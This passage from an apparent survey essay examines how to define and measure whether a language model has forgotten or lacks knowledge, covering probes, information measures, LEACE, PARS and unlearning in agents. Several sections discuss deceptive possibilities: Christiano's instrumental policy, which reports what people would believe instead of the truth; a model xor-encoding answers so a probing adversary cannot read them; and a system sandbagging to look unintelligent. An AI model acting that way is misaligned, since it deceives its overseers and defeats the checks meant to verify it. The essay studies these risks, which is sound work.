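The form of the question also affected the result. On hazardous biology, RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2%, compared with over 41% for two other methods, and earlier linear probes had found little in the RMU model's hidden states. But free-text probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. These probes are also linear layers followed by softmax, so a more complex formula does not explain their advantage. A multiple-choice test can fail after unlearning disturbs the ranking of a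 few tokens at one position, whereas a written answer draws on the whole vocabulary at every step.

The probes were not tested on a control model that never saw the forgotten material, so we do not know how much they could have guessed. With 20 questions per author, splitting the data by question would also let a probe train on other facts about the same author. A probe that learns that Voss writes in Norwegian might guess Oslo. Deeb and Roger avoided this by choosing facts that give little information about each other.

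*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design with an artificial language. Each hidden symbol can produce text by several rules, and fine-tuning deletes some of them. The probe learns to identify symbols from sequences that use only the kept rules. It is then tested on sequences that use a deleted rule for the symbol it must identify. The probe cannot learn the deleted rules during its own training, so a high score shows that the network still represents them. A low score is ambiguous, because the network might represent the deleted rules differently from the kept ones.

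*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports evidence that requires no probe. A model learned facts one after another, and later facts made it fail questions about earlier ones. When training consisted of repeated statements, it raised the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, and about 69% of that increase remained for facts the model could no longer use in any answer. About 69% of the wrong answers gave the newest fact. This resembles the obfuscation that Sun and colleagues describe, but it happened without any attempt at unlearning.

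*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares hidden states for the same input before and after unlearning. They were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply after that. The paper concludes that the sensitive knowledge remains largely intact in the earlier layers, which is plausible, but similarity alone cannot establish it. A fact such as a birthplace may occupy a tiny part of a hidden state, so removing it would hardly change the overall similarity, and the early layers may never have contained it.

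### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains decoders on four intermediate layers to predict the forgotten text, and trains the model to make them fail. The model minimises

forget loss + α · retain loss − β · (average loss of the best decoders),

where α and β set the weight of each aim. The forget loss comes from negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that makes the unwanted answers less probable. PARS took about two hours longer to train than NPO alone and needed 15% to 50% more graphics memory.

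The results on the fictitious authors include how often a reply implied the true answer:

| Model | One reply (%) | Within 64 sampled replies (%) | One reply after brief retraining (%) | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | −1.8 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | −3.6 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | −3.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | −104.6 |

PARS has the lowest rate for a single reply, and its score on the retained authors, 34.7%, is slightly above the original model's 30.9%. But it does no better than NPO after retraining, and the true answer still appears in most sets of 64 replies. That many replies may often include a lucky guess, so this figure also needs a comparison with a model that never saw the authors.

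On the news articles, PARS held up better under retraining. Its score for reproducing deleted articles rose to 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist retraining. Its score for answering questions about them was 45.3, compared with 50.1 for SAM. The PARS scores are therefore 35% and 10% lower. The paper's introduction reports reductions of 61% and 19%, and "perfect forgetting" on the fictitious authors, but its tables do not support these claims.

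The membership score measures how familiar a text is to the model, and Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better. But an abnormally low score can reveal that a text was deleted, as in Brimhall and colleagues' experiments, and the score of −104.6 is so far below the others that it probably does.

### Information that a particular reader can use

Since raw mutual information counts even what nobody can extract, a measure of leakage should name the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by choosing a class 𝒱 of predictors. Each predictor f takes a hidden state r and returns probabilities f[r] for the answers. The class must also let the observer ignore r. The uncertainty left for this observer is the average surprise of the best predictor in the class,

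H_𝒱(Y|R) = inf E[−log f[R](Y)], taken over f in 𝒱,

and the *usable information* is the reduction from what the observer could achieve without R:

I_𝒱(R→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|R).

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If R and Y are independent, it is zero for any class.

Processing can increase usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. Suppose a hidden state contains two random bits and Y is whether they match. A linear predictor gains no information about Y from this state. If the next layer computes whether the bits match, the predictor can read the answer there and gains 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message.

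If usable information is zero, no predictor in the class does better on average than the best one that ignores the hidden state. A larger class might do better, and so might the same class at a later layer. A linear probe's failure at layer 10 therefore does not show that a probe would fail at layer 20, or even that the model won't state the answer. Testers must also estimate usable information from samples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks predictably with more data if the class is simple enough.

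Hewitt and colleagues extend the measure to condition on a baseline. With the prompt C as the baseline, it becomes

I_𝒱(R→Y|C) = H_𝒱(Y|C) − H_𝒱(Y|C,R).

A tester can estimate the conditional measure, the usable information that a hidden state adds to a baseline, by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on both, then comparing their losses. Hewitt and colleagues used the input words as their baseline when they studied grammar in ELMo, an early language model. When they subtracted the baseline's score from the hidden state's, usable information about parts of speech appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. The conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss was information that the words already supplied.

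Unlike I(R;Y|C), this quantity can be positive for a single network with fixed weights, because a simple probe cannot compute a birthplace from the author's name. But it can also be positive when the network computes the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. If the prompt gives Voss's birthplace as an anagram and the network solves it, the hidden state makes the answer usable even though the weights never contained it. A tester should therefore run the same probes on a model that was not trained on any text about the author.

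In these terms, PARS is designed to minimise the information a decoder can use. If the decoder is always the best in its class, its loss cannot exceed that of a decoder that ignores the hidden state, so this part of the objective does not reward the model for pushing the decoder's performance below chance. The guarantee covers only the layers and the type of decoder used in training.

An average can also miss a single fact that survived unlearning. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a *pointwise* version of the measure, which compares the predictor's surprisal for one answer with and without the input. It is negative when the input lowers the probability the predictor assigns to that answer. A tester could use it to look for individual birthplaces that survived unlearning.

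### A reader who has to learn

A real observer does not start with the best predictor in a class but has to find one from examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore define information for an agent with a prior and a set of examples d. The agent's uncertainty is its average surprise at the true answers:

H_agent(Y|d) = −Σ p(y) log p_agent(y|d).

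Their *Bayesian mutual information* is the amount by which the hidden state reduces this surprise:

I_agent(R→Y|d) = H_agent(Y|d) − H_agent(Y|R,d).

The true frequencies p(y) weight the sum, so an agent cannot gain information merely by being confident. Suppose two independent variables each have four equally likely values, and the agent wrongly believes they tend to match. It gives the matching value probability 2/5 and each of the others 1/5. Its average surprise rises from 2 bits to 2.07, so the information is −0.07 bits. Processing can make an answer easier to learn, so this measure, like usable information, violates the data-processing inequality.

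The measure starts at zero if the agent's prior gives the hidden state no influence. As examples accumulate, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth, and usable information if they do not. Pimentel and Cotterell measured this growth for grammatical properties in four languages. With few examples, probes predicted English grammatical relations worse with hidden states from BERT and similar models than without them, because the probes overfitted.

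A result of zero or below means only that this agent has not yet learned to read the answer from this many examples. A probe that fails after 320 questions about fictitious authors might succeed after 3,000. A tester can plot the measure against the number of examples and compare the curve with that of a model that was never trained on those authors. Ordinary mutual information cannot provide such a curve because it assumes that the observer already knows the true probabilities.

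### Erasing an answer from linear readers

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, introduced a way to edit hidden states that comes with a proof. The paper calls a concept *linearly guarded* if no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as the log loss defined above. It proves that this holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept.

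LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states:

r(x) = x − Q⁺PQ(x − E[X]).

Q rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and Q⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the hidden states makes their average the same for every value of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction.

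In one experiment, LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Applying LEACE once does not stop a later layer from computing the answer again, as the example of the two matching bits shows, so the paper also applies it to each layer in turn. When this procedure removed part-of-speech information from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

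A successful erasure shows that the averages are equal, but a linear score may still help distinguish the groups. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is always 0 for Oslo. For Lima it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest, so both averages are 0. Linear guardedness holds, yet the coordinate determines the city completely. Guessing "Lima" whenever the coordinate exceeds 0.5 and "Oslo" otherwise is right 95% of the time if the cities are equally common. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and the proportion of wrong guesses is not one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly observes that a linear score can rank one group above the other even when their averages are equal.

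*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes guarding a concept overall from guarding it within each category of some task. If a coordinate is high for novelists from Oslo and poets from Lima, and low for poets from Oslo and novelists from Lima, the city averages can be equal, but anyone who knows Voss is a novelist can still read her birthplace from the coordinate.

No comparable guarantee exists against all nonlinear readers. *LEACE* conjectures that achieving such a guarantee without damaging the hidden states is intractable unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the network could encrypt the concept, and an editor could not find what to remove.

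### Agents that remember and search

An AI agent may also answer from stored notes or a web search. The hidden states then contain information that the weights do not, so a definition has to state which components count as "the model". *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model together with its memory store, its tools and the policy for using them. It requires unlearning to hold within a declared boundary of access. The average score for recovering the forgotten facts must stay below a limit for every permitted route and questioning strategy, and the agent's performance on other tasks must not fall too far.

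Their experiments applied three unlearning methods to two models with 8 billion parameters each, and tested them on 200 questions about forgotten TOFU authors and 3,800 about retained ones. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. KL minimisation, which raises the error on forgotten answers while holding other predictions near their original values, gave these scores for Qwen3-8B:

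| What the agent could use | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Unlearned weights | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Unlearned weights and memory | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| Unlearned weights and web search | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| Unlearned weights, memory and web search | 36.9 | 63.0 |

KL minimisation had the lowest score of the three methods on forgotten authors when Qwen3-8B used only its weights, but the highest when the model could also use memory and search. Someone who tested only the weights would have picked the wrong method for the complete agent.

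It is less clear that the memory store *restored* the forgotten facts. Lin and colleagues say that the memory and search stores never contained those facts, but elsewhere describe building the stores from the profiles of all 200 authors. The score for retained authors rose more than twice as much as the score for forgotten ones, which is consistent with stores that held only the retained authors' profiles. In that case, the notes may have helped the model recall what its weights still contained, or only made its wording closer to the reference answers.

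The low scores with web search do not show successful forgetting either. With search but no memory, Qwen3-8B gave an empty answer to about a quarter of the questions, whether or not it was supposed to have forgotten the author. With both search and memory, it searched on only 0.5% of the questions about authors it should have forgotten, so searching cannot explain why it scored higher than with memory alone.

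Testing each component separately is not enough, because two components together can reveal what neither reveals alone, as with the one-time pad. For example, the weights might contain the birthplace of Voss's translator, and a note in memory might record whether the two women come from the same city.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), proposes that every removal request specify which components it covers and how long the removal must last. The duration matters because an agent can later look up a deleted fact and save it in memory. The survey also separates the components an operator must clear from those it can change, and treats a claim of removal as unsupported if any required route to the fact remains untested. If the request covers the open web, an agent with unrestricted search can still recover the founding year of the WHO, however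 thoroughly the developer has cleaned its weights.

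## Hiding what humans are like from a model

A developer might want to hide a broad subject from a model, such as what humans are like, rather than the answer to a single question. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Paul Christiano (2021) asked whether a model that knew little about humans would be more likely to answer their questions honestly. Mutual information is hard to apply to this case because it needs a variable that differs between worlds, and humans are the same in every world where anyone can train a model.

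### Honest answers and predicted answers

Suppose a model monitors a reservoir through a camera and other sensors, and people train it by supplying the right answers to questions about the water. The model could learn an honest policy, which reports what it has worked out about the reservoir, or it could learn to report what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers as long as the people are right. If a prankster hangs a photograph of a full reservoir in front of the camera, a model that reads the other sensors may detect that the level has fallen. The honest policy then gives the answer "low", and the other gives "full". Christiano calls the second one the *instrumental policy* and worries that it may be easier to learn.

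Developers could try to prevent this by telling the model little about humans, or by hiding details of how they train it. A model that cannot predict people might answer honestly instead. Training can produce the instrumental policy by reusing a model of humans that the AI has already built for other purposes. An AI with no information about humans would have nothing to reuse, and Christiano agrees that this would completely remove that particular danger. Hiding the information would also defeat the specific arguments in two of his earlier posts that honest models are hard to train.

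Christiano nevertheless thinks the approach is probably a bad one. Anything people have made reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them, so some information will leak. A policy partway between the honest and the instrumental one could exploit this information, even though the honest policy may have no use for it. He says a moderate leak might be harmless but would make him uncomfortable.

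Even when information is hidden, the AI can still arrive at the instrumental policy by using its observations to work out what a human would believe on seeing them, and then answering according to those beliefs. In the reservoir example, it would infer that anyone looking at the photograph believes the reservoir is full. Christiano points out that the training answers already provide enough information to infer how humans picture the world. A developer cannot withhold those answers, because the model learns how to answer from them.

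Christiano's broader objection is that the plan amounts to "security through obscurity", because it depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that becomes steadily better at working things out. A good cipher stays secure even if everything but its key is known. He sometimes hopes to make the training process too complicated for the instrumental policy to reason about, but he would do this by adding more machine-learning systems, so that the complexity can grow with the model. He compares this to hiding a key, or to giving the defender more computing power, rather than hiding the design. For now, he prefers methods that would work even if the AI understood humans and its own training well.

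### An adversary in place of other worlds

In *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, Hobson forbids an AI's actions from carrying information about a secret. One commenter on Christiano's post recommended this work as a direction for any design that is safe only while the AI does not know something. Another comment describes such designs as a game in which the model computes intermediate states, an adversary tries to extract facts about the forbidden subject from them, and training changes the model until the adversary fails. PARS, the method that trains a model against its own probes, has this form.

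The game works as a measurement only if the adversary does not already know the answers. In the definition of mutual information, the target is a random variable that the adversary does not observe directly. If the target is a password, a developer can run the process many times with different passwords and check whether the adversary's guesses change too. This test is impossible for facts about human psychology, because nobody can retrain the model in a world where those facts are different.

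Differences between people provide an ensemble of a kind. About one person in ten is left-handed, so the handedness of a randomly chosen person has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a tester can check whether a model has information about it. But a model can know this proportion without having information about anyone in particular. The proportion is constant across the ensemble, as is everything that all people share. An AI that predicts what its trainers will say relies heavily on such shared features, so ignorance about individuals would not be enough to hide what humans are like from it.

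Randomising the order of options in a multiple-choice test does not help much either. The variable this creates is the position of the right option, and an adversary that understands people can find that option without looking at the model.

The comment therefore considers training the adversary to answer questions about humans. The developer must then find a way to stop the adversary from learning the facts itself. Holding back some questions for a final test, as Deeb and Roger did, works when the facts are independent and unguessable. But facts about human psychology are connected, so an adversary that has learned to answer half the questions has also learned a good deal about the other half.

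A tester could allow for this, as in conditional probing, by counting only what access to the model's hidden states adds to the adversary's score. Suppose the adversary is asked many yes-or-no questions about people and guesses whenever it has no answer. Suppose also that it knows some proportion of the answers beforehand and can read some proportion of all the answers from the hidden states, whether or not it already knew them.

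| Known beforehand | Readable from the hidden states | Score without the model | Score with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Half | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| All | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| None | 5% | 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |

An adversary that already knows everything about people gains nothing from the hidden states, even if the model knows everything too. The obvious precaution is to limit the adversary's learning time or computing power, but it may then be too weak to find answers that the model contains, as in the last row. The comment raises the possibility that a model might learn about the subject and easily obscure what it has learned. For example, it could xor each answer with a bit that depends in a complicated way on the wording of the question. The later layers could undo the xor, but a small adversary could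 not distinguish the result from noise. Training rewards the model equally for this disguise and for real ignorance, because the adversary fails in both cases.

No single budget for the adversary resolves this dilemma, but a tester could repeat the comparison over a range of budgets and look for any at which the hidden states help. A clear gain would be good evidence that the model knows something about people, while finding no gain would be weak evidence of ignorance. The budget needed to undo the disguise might also be enough for the adversary to learn the subject without the hidden states.

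### Statements, variables and content

The difficulty is that a statement can have content even when the random variable for its truth is constant. "People need sleep" has content because it describes the world as being one way and not another. But if every world in the ensemble contains people who need sleep, the variable for whether the statement is true has only one value, with probability 1. Its entropy is zero, so its mutual information with anything is zero, including a model that prints the statement on request and a model that has never encountered it.

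A tester can make the entropy positive by including worlds in which the statement is false, but different choices of worlds lead to different variables. For example, the statement "people sleep eight hours, at night" can be tested against eight equally likely worlds, one for each combination of a length of sleep (4, 8, 12 or 16 hours) and a time (night or day). Suppose that a model has recorded only the time in each world. The statement is the right answer to each of the following questions, but the model's information depends on which question the tester asks.

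| Question | Entropy of the answer | Information in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Do people sleep at night or by day? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| How many hours do people sleep? | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Do people sleep eight hours, at night: yes or no? | 0.54 bits | 0.14 bits |
| How long do people sleep, and when? | 3 bits | 1 bit |

The amount of information a model has about a statement is undefined until someone lists the alternatives. For a statement about human sleep, biologists might list only sleep patterns that could have evolved in an ape, while someone else might include never sleeping at all.

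Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), gave a measure that applies to single statements. They started from a simple formal language. A *state description* settles, for every individual and every basic property in that language, whether the individual has the property. The content of a statement consists in the state descriptions that it excludes. If m(s) is the share of the total weight that belongs to the state descriptions in which s is true, then

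cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s).

The first measure, cont, is the total weight of the state descriptions that s excludes. The second, inf, converts this weight to bits, and its values add for statements that are independent under m. If the state descriptions are the eight combinations of length and time, with equal weights, "people sleep at night" excludes four of them, so its cont is 1/2 and its inf is 1 bit. "People sleep eight hours, at night" excludes seven, so its cont is 7/8 and its inf is 3 bits. "If people sleep at night, they sleep eight hours" excludes three, so its inf is 0.68 bits.

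Entropy is the average of inf over the possible answers to a question, provided that the answers' probabilities equal their logical weights. The language sets these weights, regardless of how often anything happens. "People sleep at night" has 1 bit of content even if nobody doubts it, but its entropy would be zero in an ensemble where it is always true. Content doesn't depend on truth either, so the false statement "people sleep sixteen hours, by day" also has 3 bits. A tautology has no content because it excludes nothing. A contradiction excludes every state description and so has the most content possible, which many philosophers have found hard to accept.

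This theory measures content, but it does not solve Christiano's problem. Someone still has to choose the language and the weights, which amounts to listing the alternatives. More importantly, a statement's content is a relation between the statement and the possible worlds. It does not involve the model, so it cannot show whether the model's weights contain the statement or anything equivalent to it.

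### Topics, theories and skills

A tester can form the alternative to a single statement by negating it, but a topic has no such obvious alternative. Hobson suggests keeping a detailed understanding of network protocols, the human genome and human psychology secret from his AI. The genome is the most like a password, because it is a string with four possible letters at each position, although most such strings would not produce a living thing. To treat human psychology this way, someone would have to write out possible psychologies and assign probabilities to them. Testers usually use a questionnaire instead, but that only tests whether the model can answer those questions. A model might fail a thousand questions on memory and emotion and still predict very well which excuse a tired employee will give for being late.

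Theories raise a further problem because scientists can rarely list all the alternatives to a theory. Suppose the unwanted knowledge is the theory that people dislike losing a sum of money more than they like gaining it. One list of alternatives might contain only the opposite theory and the theory that losses and gains matter equally. Another might include theories on which attitudes to losses depend on age, hunger or the weather, and others that no psychologist has thought of. Many of these theories make the same predictions about most of what people do. A model that had learned only the behaviour they predict in common could predict people well but would have little information about which theory on the second list was true.

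Skills may not be answers to questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* distinguishes propositional knowledge, such as Susan's knowledge that Alyssa is a musician, from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and notes that philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Jason Stanley, whom it cites, argues that knowing how to do something is a kind of propositional knowledge. On his view, a cyclist knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. Even if he is right, a tester would need a list of possible ways of riding, with their probabilities, to measure the cyclist's information, and no such list exists.

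People have demanded that image generators lose the ability to imitate artists' styles. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) describes the dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could closely imitate living artists' styles. The artists wanted the developer, Stability AI, to remove their works from the training data. For version 2.0, the company filtered explicit images out of the data and retrained the model, but it did not remove the artists' works. Other developers have tried to make finished models unlearn styles such as Van Gogh's. According to Aslam and colleagues, these methods make a style harder to produce but not impossible, and one group of researchers concedes that adversarial prompts may still cause partial leakage.

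To define what it means for a model to have no information about Van Gogh's style, a tester could imagine worlds in which painters' names are shuffled, so that the name "Van Gogh" belongs at random to one of a hundred styles. A model trained on images without names would have no information about which style the name belongs to. But it could still paint swirling skies in thick strokes for a user who described them, which is probably what a living artist would object to. To make the style itself the variable, the tester would have to describe the other ways Van Gogh might have painted.

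Leaving data out of training removes the need to list the variables to be hidden. If an artist's work and everything influenced by it are left out, the weights are independent of any variable that affects only the excluded data, including variables nobody has thought to define. This may be feasible for a little-known artist, but it is not feasible for human psychology, at least with a language model. People wrote nearly all the text such a model could learn from, and a model that wrote the rest would itself have learned from people.

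Sometimes a tester can find a variable that captures the harmful *use* of a skill. In Christiano's case this is the ability to predict the answers that people give. Let T be the true answer to a randomly chosen yes-or-no question, Y the answer a person would give, and O the model's output. If people get 10% of the questions wrong, whichever answer is true, a model that always predicts them perfectly has

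I(O;Y|T) = H(Y|T) = 0.47 bits.

A model that always gives the true answer has I(O;Y|T) = 0, because its output provides no information about the person beyond the truth. Measuring this requires variation in the questions, but not in human nature. The quantity measures the model's behavior rather than its knowledge of people, so an honest model that understands human error very well would pass. A model that makes innocent mistakes might fail if it finds the same questions hard as people do. The tester also has to know the true answers to questions people get wrong, and the two policies both score zero on questions that people always answer correctly.

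### Information in a computer and in its case

Even when a variable is available, information about it may not be what a developer means by knowledge. Alex Flint (2021) looked for a definition of knowledge in terms of physics in a series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge*. He wanted to determine whether knowledge was building up in a given region of a closed physical system without first deciding which parts of the system were agents or had beliefs.

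His main example is a computer inside a shipping container. It scans the container with a camera until it finds a certain object, then records the object's position in memory. An experimenter repeats this many times with the object in different places. The mutual information between the computer and its surroundings rises during each search, whatever format the computer uses to store the position. So far, mutual information seems a good measure of what the computer has learned.

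But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond there, so over time the surface of the case also gains a lot of mutual information with the object's position. Few people would say the case knows where the object is. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because mutual information does not measure whether the information is useful and accessible.

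He adds an example about self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is clearly learning something. However, the mutual information between the computer and itself is the computer's entropy, I(X;X) = H(X), whether or not it has drawn the diagram. This example is less damaging than the first, because a tester can treat the memory and the processor as two variables, and the mutual information between them rises as the computer draws the diagram. This again requires an ensemble, here of computers with different processors.

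Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, replied that the example of the case depends on the prior. He compared it to a one-time pad in which the object's position is the message, the marks on the case are the cryptogram, and all the other influences on the photons (B) are the key. Flint's argument works if B is the same in every repetition. Under a more realistic prior, nobody knows B, the marks are noisy, and the counterexample fails. The marks are informative to someone who knows B, as they are on photographic film.

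This reply works only if the noise is severe. The other influences, unlike the key of a one-time pad, need not be exactly random, and light falls on many parts of the case at once. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each spot on the case matches the object's side only 51% of the time. A single spot carries 0.0003 bits about the object's side. If the errors at different spots are independent, the majority among 10,000 spots is right 97.7% of the time, so together they carry at least 0.84 bits. The unknown influences would have to disturb all the spots in a coordinated way to hide the object's position.

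Varma's reply also shows that whether mutual information is "necessary" for knowledge depends on the ensemble. If the prior is uncertain enough, the marks have no mutual information with the position, yet an observer who knows B can read the position from them. A developer who wants to keep a fact from a model should therefore be wary of assuming a lot of noise to show that the information is zero, because the model may know more about the noise than the developer does.

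Flint introduced the series with *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). In the comments, a pseudonymous reader, duck_master, argued that mutual information is "basically the right definition" of knowledge about the world, and accepted that a rock can therefore have knowledge. A rock orbiting the Earth absorbs photons reflected from human activity, so anyone able to examine its quantum state for long enough could learn about that activity. On this view, the rock has this knowledge only as a quantum object, not as an ordinary large object described by its chemistry and its biggest cracks.

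Flint answered with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. He might switch it off if it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, but he would worry less if it had only recorded some videos of people, even though such an understanding could be derived from them. He was therefore looking for information that is also ready for use in action. He did not want to ask the machine what it knows, or even what it would bet on, because a deceptive system might accept losses to look unintelligent. In response, duck_master separated knowledge from *actionable* knowledge, which requires a representation simple enough for an agent to use. A computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes has knowledge that is not actionable.

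Flint's own attempts to add usefulness to the definition faced counterexamples. In one, he counted only information in a system's digital states, such as the zeros and ones of a memory, which excludes the case. But a video camera that never stops recording would then have more knowledge than a person. In another, he required that the system's actions become more finely tuned to its environment. This rules out sailors who map a coastline but whose ship sinks before anyone uses the map, even though they seem to have gained knowledge that was then lost.

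Lorenzo, another commenter, proposed measuring the knowledge in a region by how many yes-or-no questions about a subject a "blank observer" could confidently answer after examining the region with limited effort. A blank observer has had no previous contact with the subject. By this measure, the case and the rock contain little knowledge, because extracting it would take enormous effort. Flint liked this idea, and compared a chemistry textbook with the research papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the laboratory equipment behind the data. With each step back, an observer could in principle answer more questions, but would have to do more work. The textbook is the most useful for someone who wants to make a particular molecule.

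The limit on effort plays the same role as the class of predictors in usable information. Lorenzo's proposal also has the same difficulties as the adversary game. The tester has to know the subject well enough to check the answers, while the observer must know nothing about it. No person qualifies as a blank observer for human psychology. The questions also need to be grouped, because otherwise one could ask whether an apple weighs less than 10 kg, less than 10.1 kg, and so on indefinitely.

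Flint's counterexamples are cases where information is present but knowledge is not. They matter more to someone who wants to detect knowledge, for whom they are false alarms, than to someone who wants to prevent it. If a model has no information about a subject, given everything else it knows, then it has no actionable knowledge of the subject either. A developer who could show that a model has no such information about humans would not need to settle what else knowledge requires.

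### Knowledge as belief caused by information

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), connected probabilities with the content of particular statements. Let k be what the receiver already knows. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

p(s is F | r, k) = 1, but p(s is F | k) < 1.

A person knows that s is F when the information that s is F causes, or causally sustains, the person's belief that s is F.

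Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1 and, unlike mutual information, does not average over outcomes. The faulty screen that showed the right PIN nine times in ten would therefore not carry the information that the PIN is any particular number, despite its 11.49 bits of mutual information. Critics have objected that real signals almost never make anything certain. Dretske answers that some possibilities, such as a bizarre fault in a working instrument, are not relevant alternatives. This again makes the set of alternatives a matter of choice.

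The information a signal carries also depends on k. In Dretske's example, a peanut is under one of four shells. Someone who already knows that the first two are empty learns that the peanut is under the fourth when they see that the third is empty. Someone without that knowledge learns only that the peanut is not under the third. If the shells were initially equally likely, the observation is worth 1 bit to the first person and 0.42 bits to the second. A receiver who already knew where the peanut was could not get that information from any signal, because the second half of the definition would not be met. An adversary that already understands people is in the same position when it examines a model's hidden states.

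The requirement of belief distinguishes the computer from its case, because marks on the case may carry the information that the object is on the left but do not cause a belief in the case. Whether the computer has beliefs is disputed, so under Dretske's account part of Flint's problem becomes how to define belief. The causal condition is easier to apply. A program that prints "people sleep at night" in every world, because its author liked the phrase, does not know that people sleep at night, even though the sentence is true. Applying the condition still requires considering what the program would have printed if people had slept by day.

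Aslam and colleagues define knowledge for machine unlearning without requiring belief. In their minimal sense, an AI system knows X if and only if it has encoded X in such a way that it can retrieve, reproduce or act on X under appropriate conditions. They also require knowledge to be accurate, unlike information, which is anything a model encodes that could change what a user believes, for instance by making a claim seem more probable.

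This distinction matters in one of their own examples. Anonymous posts falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud, and a language model trained on the posts repeats the accusation when a user mentions his name. The accusation is false, so the model has information, but not knowledge, that Dorian committed fraud. A developer who promised only that the model would not *know* this would have nothing to remove. As random variables, the model's weights may be independent of what Dorian did but depend strongly on the content of the posts. That content is therefore the right target variable for Dorian's request.

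Their definition of knowing also excludes the computer's case, because the case cannot retrieve the object's position or act on it. Whether a trained model knows something depends on which conditions count as appropriate. A model that has seen many human artefacts but cannot yet predict people would not know what humans are like if only ordinary prompts count, but it might if further training also counts. Christiano's concern requires counting further training, because training a model to answer people's questions could turn scattered information about humans into the ability to predict them.

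## Not knowing a result that can be worked out

A tester can measure what a model knows about human sleep by imagining worlds in which people sleep by day, but a mathematical result has no such alternatives. The 87,653rd digit of π is the same in every possible world, so its entropy is zero and no model has any mutual information with it. In epistemic logic, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it cannot rule out, so every agent knows the digit, even one as simple as a thermostat. Neither definition can distinguish a model that has memorised the digit from one that has never encountered it.

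Probability theory has the same difficulty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ. Under the laws of probability, a statement cannot be more probable than anything it implies, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would more sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%.

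The problem also arises outside mathematics, whenever an unwanted answer follows from facts that a model or its user still knows. For example, deleting one family relationship from a model achieves little if two others that remain imply it.

### Logical omniscience

An agent is *logically omniscient* if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, this property is the main complaint against the standard approach. It follows from the definition of K, because if φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true in every open world, then so is ψ. Hintikka recognized in 1962 that real people differ, because someone who knows p may fail to see that p entails q. One response is to read K as what is implicit in an agent's knowledge. That reading suits a developer who is worried about an observer with unlimited time, but it also implies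 that every model knows every digit of π.

Halpern and Pucella compare several repairs in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. One, *awareness*, adds a list of statements to each world, and the agent knows φ only if φ is on the list and true in every open world. This works well for an agent who lacks a concept, as William III lacked the concept of nuclear war. It is less natural for someone who understands the question about π but has not done the calculation, because no open world contains a different digit.

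*Algorithmic knowledge* defines knowledge by a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for each statement. The agent knows φ if the procedure returns "Yes". This makes the computation explicit, but someone has to specify the procedure. For example, whether an agent knows that a number is prime depends on which primality test is specified.

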